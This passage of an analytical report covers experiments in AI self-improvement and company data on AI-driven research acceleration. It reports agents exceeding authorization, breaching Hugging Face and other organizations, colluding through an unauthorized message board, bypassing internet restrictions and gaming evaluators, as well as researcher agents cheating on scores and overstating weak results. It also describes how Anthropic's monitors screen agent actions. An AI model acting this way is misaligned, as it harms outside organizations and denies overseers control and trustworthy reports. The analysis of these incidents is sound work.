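The result matters for theory because hundreds of papers use ETH to show that other problems have no fast algorithm. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues are less worried and return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, under which no algorithm solves such problems in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict it, since their exponent grows almost as fast as n. Most of the old conclusions survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for a version of 3-SAT that can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis rules out n^(1/2−ε).

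The claim also differs from AlphaEvolve's results in what people supplied. Timing could not score half-finished attempts at a refutation, and the search may have had no other evaluator. But people had formulated the hypothesis, and Dias and Lima trace several ingredients of OpenAI's proof to earlier work, including a technique for splitting one large problem into many with fewer rules. The combination appears to be new. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview printed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. In his view, that thinking is often worth more than the solution.

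## Experiments in which AI designs or modifies AI

Finding a faster sorting program does not change the AI system that found it. But when the generated algorithm is part of an AI system, such as its learning rule, an improvement may also make the next improvement easier to find. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this happening repeatedly, and experiments can at least test whether it happens once or twice.

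### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and must eventually combine them. His admittedly partial list has more than 50 blocks, including memory, attention and planning, while the notable projects he knew of had combined about six to thirteen. The other route is an "AI-generating algorithm", which starts simple and learns the blocks for itself. It would have to find good network layouts (architectures), learning algorithms, and environments to learn in. Clune expected the environments to be the hardest part, and researchers had hardly begun work on them.

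Clune gives two reasons for taking the idea seriously. One is the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the machine learn the whole system, which worked best. The other reason is evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. Evolution proves that such an algorithm is possible, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run one, and Clune concedes that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation. He thought the automatic route would probably produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

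Later work doesn't fit neatly into either route. Language models learn nearly everything from data, but people designed their architecture and wrote most of the text they learn from. Most recent experiments in self-improvement begin with a trained language model, whereas Clune wanted to start from scratch.

### Learning rules found by machine

AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, started with empty programs, changed them at random using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that learned small image-recognition tasks best. It eventually rediscovered small neural networks together with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight contributes to the error, which people had been using since the 1980s.

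Reinforcement learning offered more room for new rules. Suppose an agent predicts that a position in a game is worth 2 points and then earns 5. A common hand-written rule closes part of the gap, say a tenth, so the new prediction is 2.3. People chose both what the agent predicts (future reward) and how it corrects the prediction. In 2020, Oh and colleagues still called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

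DiscoRL, from 2025, has no equation of this kind. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) put a second neural network, the meta-network, in its place. The meta-network's output defines the loss function that an agent uses to correct its predictions and its behaviour. The discovery process works like this:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its rule is useless.
2. Many agents play, each in its own environment, and all of them learn by the meta-network's rule.
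3. The system estimates how well the agents perform, and calculates which changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better.
4. It makes those changes, and the agents go on learning with a slightly better rule.

The search therefore covers everything the meta-network can represent, which is far more than variations on one formula. People wrote the outer procedure in steps 3 and 4.

The discovery process produced the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. Oh and colleagues report that it surpassed all existing rules on those games. Notes on their paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), give its score as 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale that conventionally puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. This is the most quoted result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the discovery process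 had adjusted the learning rule to those games, even though the agents that earned the score started with no knowledge of them.

Results on other games are more informative. Oh and colleagues tried Disco57 unchanged on ProcGen, whose levels are generated by a program, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both to the discovery set, which produced a stronger rule called Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to discover either rule. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best human-designed ones. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery. The gains kept growing as the researchers added more varied environments to the discovery set.

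All these environments are games or game-like worlds with a numerical reward. It is also unclear whether this was a good way to search, because *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found "a severe lack of comparison" between methods of learning such rules. The loop ran only once, since DiscoRL made other agents learn faster but nobody used those agents to improve DiscoRL.

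### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its own code was worth making. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (Clune is one of the senior authors.) Their machine starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent: a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round goes as follows:

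1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the best agents get up to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

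A later version of the system, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, uses a similar rule for step 1 and gives it as a formula. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of its working offspring. Suppose the three best agents score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so m is 0.45. If the top agent already has four offspring, its weight is 0.62 × 1/5 = 0.12. If the agent on 0.40 has none, its weight is 0.38, so it is three times as likely to be picked.

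Building on weaker agents helped. The ancestors of the best agent included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that did worse than their own parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept only the latest version instead of an archive, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. When they had the original agent make all the edits, progress tapered off early. That second comparison is the most relevant to Good's argument because it suggests that better agents made better changes.

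After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower final score on the full benchmark suggests that scores on the tasks that guided the search may overstate an agent's broader performance.

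The changes were sensible and unspectacular. They let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. Human programmers had also thought of such features, and the best agent only matched a leading open-source agent on SWE-bench. A run took about two weeks.

The evolved agent still outperformed the original when the underlying model was changed. Its SWE-bench score was 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the original, but with OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was only from 23% to 33%. Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

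### Doubts about the coding benchmarks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but they noted that models had probably been trained on it. OpenAI, which had published SWE-bench Verified, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder and Epoch AI, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

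These faults distort comparisons between models more than they distort this experiment. The first and last agents used the same language model, so both could draw on whatever it had memorized, and a faulty test rejects correct answers from either. The last agent might still have been better at retrieving memorized solutions, and the audit makes that harder to dismiss. The gain on Polyglot, which is more obscure and less likely to be in the training data, suggests that the improvement was real, though its size is uncertain.

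### Successors that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the part that turned test results into instructions for the next change. People had written that part for coding, and it was nearly useless for other tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built agents, which they call hyperagents, that can edit that part too. In their system, that part starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

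Their agents added records of past scores and notes on what to try next. In one run, a version that reviewed research papers became too lenient, accepting 94% of them, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The agent recorded this as an over-correction and wrote stricter grounds for rejection.

On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. In paper review, where the task is to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, they rose from 0% to 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. The 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right one. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after people rewrote its instructions for the new tasks, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

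Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a transfer experiment to test whether their hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot control and had them build a grader for solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the part that makes changes so that it could not learn further. After 50 rounds the median accuracy was 63%, while hyperagents without that experience were still at zero. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 62%, and transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 10%. So the hyperagents mostly carried over a skill at making improvements, which recursive self-improvement requires.

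But the advantage faded in longer runs, in which every hyperagent could keep changing itself. After 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 64% and inexperienced ones 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced ones had barely improved on the 63% from the 50-round test, which looks like levelling off, although the two set-ups were not identical. Starting from a good human-designed grader helped more, raising the score on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In terms of the growth model, nobody has measured a value of f below 1 here.

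*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with the earlier Gödel Agent, which could also edit its procedure for making changes.

### Automated research with a score to beat

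Changing an agent's tools is only a small part of AI research. A more ambitious experiment lets agents do the work of researchers, including reading the literature, inventing training methods and testing them on other models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one behaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

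For every test, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that did poorly on one test got a low score. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

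The agents improved the score for all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, agents that optimized for only one test produced methods that did not generalize, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered a lot.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, about four per behaviour, and could not revise them after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents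 that chose their own direction.

Most of the methods were variations on published work. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself, following an existing approach. Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a smaller trial that came closer to AI training its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had optimized for this same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the early version behaves.

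*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to published AI methods in general. Its agents take a paper, get its code to run, reproduce the main result and then try to beat it. The paper reports improvements on 105 papers, averaging nearly 10% and taking about five hours each. One agent's job is to reject false gains, such as those from leaked test data. The original researchers had already supplied the problem, a working method and a result to beat, which is a large part of a research project.

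*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns against generalizing from tasks with reliable scores. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy questions, such as whether the evidence for a new model's safety is good enough. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could make systematic errors on these questions that neither they nor people notice, leaving everyone confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept this point, which is partly why they chose behaviours with public tests.

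### Automated research with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for computing. The original paper's researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

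The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after trials on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

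A lack of feedback on their progress is at most part of the explanation, because the agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents lacked the judgment to act on this criticism and added caveats to the text when they should have redesigned the study.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues think the quality was too poor for this to matter. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original harness is a less likely cause. The results apply to models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

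Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know their origin. In 2025, for example, one of three papers by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But review at AI conferences is partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that succeed.

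### What people kept fixed

| Experiment | Base model | Goal | Evaluator | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | None; all networks start with random weights | More reward | Game rewards | Computing for many agents at once |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for solving Polyglot tasks | Solve more coding tasks | The benchmarks' own tests | 80 rounds, about two weeks on SWE-bench |
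| Hyperagents | Frozen language models | Higher scores in set domains | Fixed tests for each domain | 80 to 200 rounds in the main runs |
| Alignment research (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 as researcher, small open models as subjects | Reduce one named behaviour | Three to five tests and a check for damage | Up to 48 hours, 30 minutes of training per method |
| Open questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer a given question in a publishable paper | The original researchers | Six days, $3,000 of model credit, computing |

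The frozen base model limits how far a self-modifying agent can improve. Better tools help the model use the ability it has, but eventually it will be using most of that ability. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the computing it would take. Letting agents change the evaluator would take less computing but be riskier, since the easiest way to raise a score is often to make the test easier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed partly for safety, though in a preliminary trial they let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents.

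In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang gives two reasons why self-improvement still depends on people. People decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI is not good enough at judging its own results. He calls verification "the real gap". The alignment experiment supports his point about verification, because the agents did well when people had already built good tests. The open-question experiment suggests a further gap, because an agent that responds badly to criticism gains little from it.

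Clune is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement, and he compared self-improving AI to image generation a decade ago, shortly before it became good. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such systems, so he has a financial stake in their success. Even so, he put the chance of a self-improving AI at only about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

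## Reports from systems in use

Companies now run algorithms that AI wrote, and they use AI for much of the work of building new AI. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which decide what to measure and what to publish.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google's data centres use a scheduling program to choose a machine for each job. Jobs need both processors and memory, and a bad match wastes one of them. For example, if a machine has 10 free processors and 40 gigabytes of free memory, a job that needs 2 processors and all 40 gigabytes leaves the other 8 processors idle. AlphaEvolve, a search system in which language models rewrite programs, produced a short rule for choosing machines that wastes less capacity. In their 2025 paper, Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. They first tested it in a simulator,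 using records of past workloads, and then put it into production, where their measurements agreed with the simulation.

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the block size. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel originally took about 5% of the training time, because running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by 19%.

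AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it made the training of their successors slightly more efficient. This is a very mild case of AI improving AI outside an experiment. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

AlphaEvolve also reportedly removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and Google's chip engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. The standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage. In May 2026, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. He may have meant a different circuit, and he gave no figure for what it saves.

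That comment appeared in a longer list of results that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team published for the system's first anniversary. The table combines some of these results with the earlier ones.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing power recovered | Production |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster, 1% less training time for Gemini | Production |
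| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less data written to storage per request | Google's infrastructure |
| Correction of DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | A model that helps scientists at the company PacBio |
| Circuits for a quantum computer | Error ten times lower | Experiments on a real chip |
| Settings for a power grid | Usable solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Simulation |

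The power-grid result has the largest numbers but is the furthest from use. Grid operators have to set the output of power stations so that supply meets demand without overloading any line. Google had trained a neural network to propose such settings, but only 14% of its proposals stayed within all the limits. After AlphaEvolve's changes, more than 88% did, though a grid operator would still need another method for the rest. Kohli and Vahdat write in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve "demonstrated the potential to stabilize power grids in simulations", although Google's blog post does not mention simulation.

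The genomics result is closer to everyday use. AlphaEvolve improved a Google model that corrects reading errors from PacBio's DNA sequencing machines. Aaron Wenger of PacBio said the better data "might" lead researchers to unknown disease-causing mutations, but nobody has yet reported a medical discovery from it.

Google also reports gains for its customers. The logistics company FM Logistic, for example, improved its routes by 10.4% and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. This was a small operation, since those figures imply that the routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year before the change. Google did not say how many projects failed, so readers cannot estimate how often AlphaEvolve helps. The production results are still good evidence that an AI-made algorithm can be worth using, because Google had a strong incentive to drop a scheduling rule that wasted its machines.

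### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. People may have typed much less than 20%, because the remaining lines include some that other software generated and, since the records have gaps, may include some that Claude wrote. TechSpot reports that Google's figure for AI-written code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026.

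The share of code written by AI doesn't measure progress, partly because it leaves out how much code is produced. If AI starts writing 80% of a company's code and the company produces as much software as before, AI's share has risen but output hasn't. Anthropic does report output. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Up to 20% of that code is not attributed to Claude, which would be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, so Claude's true share is probably higher than the share attributed to it.

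Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. One programmer may need 300 lines for something another does in 100, and the longer version is often worse. Anthropic accepts this and calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Then there is everything researchers do besides coding. In July, METR (2026) worked out what eight times the code might mean for a researcher's total output. One of its models is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

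output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. If β is one half, and code grows eightfold while other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. In all of METR's models, output more than doubled. The models count a line of code today as equal in quality and concision to one from before 2025, so their estimates would be too high if Claude's code is wordier. They also leave out any help AI gives with other work, which would make the estimates too low.

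Finally, one stage of the work can hold up the rest. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing more code, people could not review it fast enough. Similarly, a large improvement to the Gemini kernel made little difference overall because the kernel was only 5% of the work.

Asking staff about their own productivity avoids the problem of counting lines, but their estimates may be too high. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people had probably not considered the question carefully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, with low confidence, that the benefit was about the same as having everyone work 1.55 times as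 fast.

### How much research AI leads

In September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organization Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

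Anthropic calculated these percentages by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records, which cover only what people happened to write down. The models may also overstate or understate Claude's part in a project, and outsiders cannot check this without the records. The rise since February is probably real, because a rating error would need to have grown very quickly to explain it. The exact figure of 26% is less reliable. It also has the same weakness as the share of code, since the work Claude leads may be easier or less important than the rest.

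In one test of Claude's research ability, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Mythos Preview achieves a 52-fold speedup on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, as in most experiments in automated research, so the test doesn't show whether Claude could choose them itself.

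Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes, but these results aren't evidence that it could replace the researchers' judgment.

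OpenAI announced a milestone of its own on September 6. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No outside body certified this. OpenAI's figures show that its researchers have come to use agents heavily:

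- For every eight-hour day that a member of the research organization worked in mid-August, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, at the prices customers pay.
- Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
- High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

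The 3.1 days measure running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company had much more computing power by then, so agents cannot be the only cause of the increase.

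### Whether AI development has sped up

If AI makes research much more productive, the resulting models should improve faster. Until the autumn of 2026, most assessments showed little sign of this. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR singled out the staff survey as weak evidence.

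Outside analysts could study only public models. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People developed that technique, so the acceleration does not show that AI was speeding up research. Mythos Preview then seemed to be a large jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may just have been a much larger model, in which case the faster pace might not last. It also mentions a recalculation by the technologist Ramez Naam that makes the jump look smaller, but says his graph may contain errors. In September, Naam was still asking,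 "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?"

METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. They had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

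METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this estimate is very uncertain. At a pace of 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 1.4 to 2.4. This finding may therefore be compatible with Anthropic's earlier one, but the earlier one is no longer good evidence that AI has made no difference.

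Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from that for Haiku 5.5. Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. He concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The outside analysts lacked the data that would have changed their minds, so they were not careless.

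There are good reasons for caution about METR's result. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved fastest, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

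In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, although the company's pace had only doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

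METR also heard that people still do the research, with AI mainly as an assistant, although fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. In the growth model, a doubled pace could mean that f has fallen below 1 and each doubling will take less time than the last. It could equally mean a single increase to a faster but steady rate, and one year of data is not enough to tell which.

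Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands in relation to that policy.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an intruder had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably carried out the attack between July 11 and 13, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents had gained access to another company's systems without permission, and OpenAI discovered that they had also compromised its own research infrastructure.

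METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on August 26. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked more than to steal the answers.

This resembles Sakana AI's search loop exploiting a fault in its evaluator, except that here the consequences reached another company. The agents apparently needed only a strong tendency to pursue a good score and the ability to get past the barriers around the test, not a wish for freedom or power.

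The attack is serious evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but weak evidence of general intelligence. Computer worms were already spreading through networks in the 1980s, though they could do nothing else. OpenAI's agents were far more capable, since they shared information and worked together for days. But they did this in cybersecurity, where current models are especially strong, so the incident reveals little about how well they would run a school or learn a trade. It does show that a system can be dangerous before it meets any demanding definition of AGI.

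Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30, when it said that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. These cases differ somewhat from the one at Hugging Face because incorrect settings had exposed real organizations to models that were supposed to attack test targets. Human error was partly responsible, but a model that reliably recognized the limits of its task would have done less harm.

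At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later published figures on how it monitors its agents, about 30,000 of which work on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags around 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, so human supervision depends on whether the monitors pass on the right records.

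On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used, then restored it with more restrictions. The company paused some training, as Ghaffary also reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, while other research continued.

Despite these measures, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's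 agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI's data from August suggest that pausing one model does not necessarily slow a company down. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

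## Surveys of experts and the public

Tests and company records describe existing systems. Researchers also survey people's opinions to estimate when more capable systems might arrive and how dangerous they might be. A good survey can establish what a group believes, but the whole group may be wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no resolved forecasts that would show whose predictions to trust.

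### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, with nearly the same questions. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Most definitions of AGI require far less. AI Impacts asks respondents to judge what will be feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

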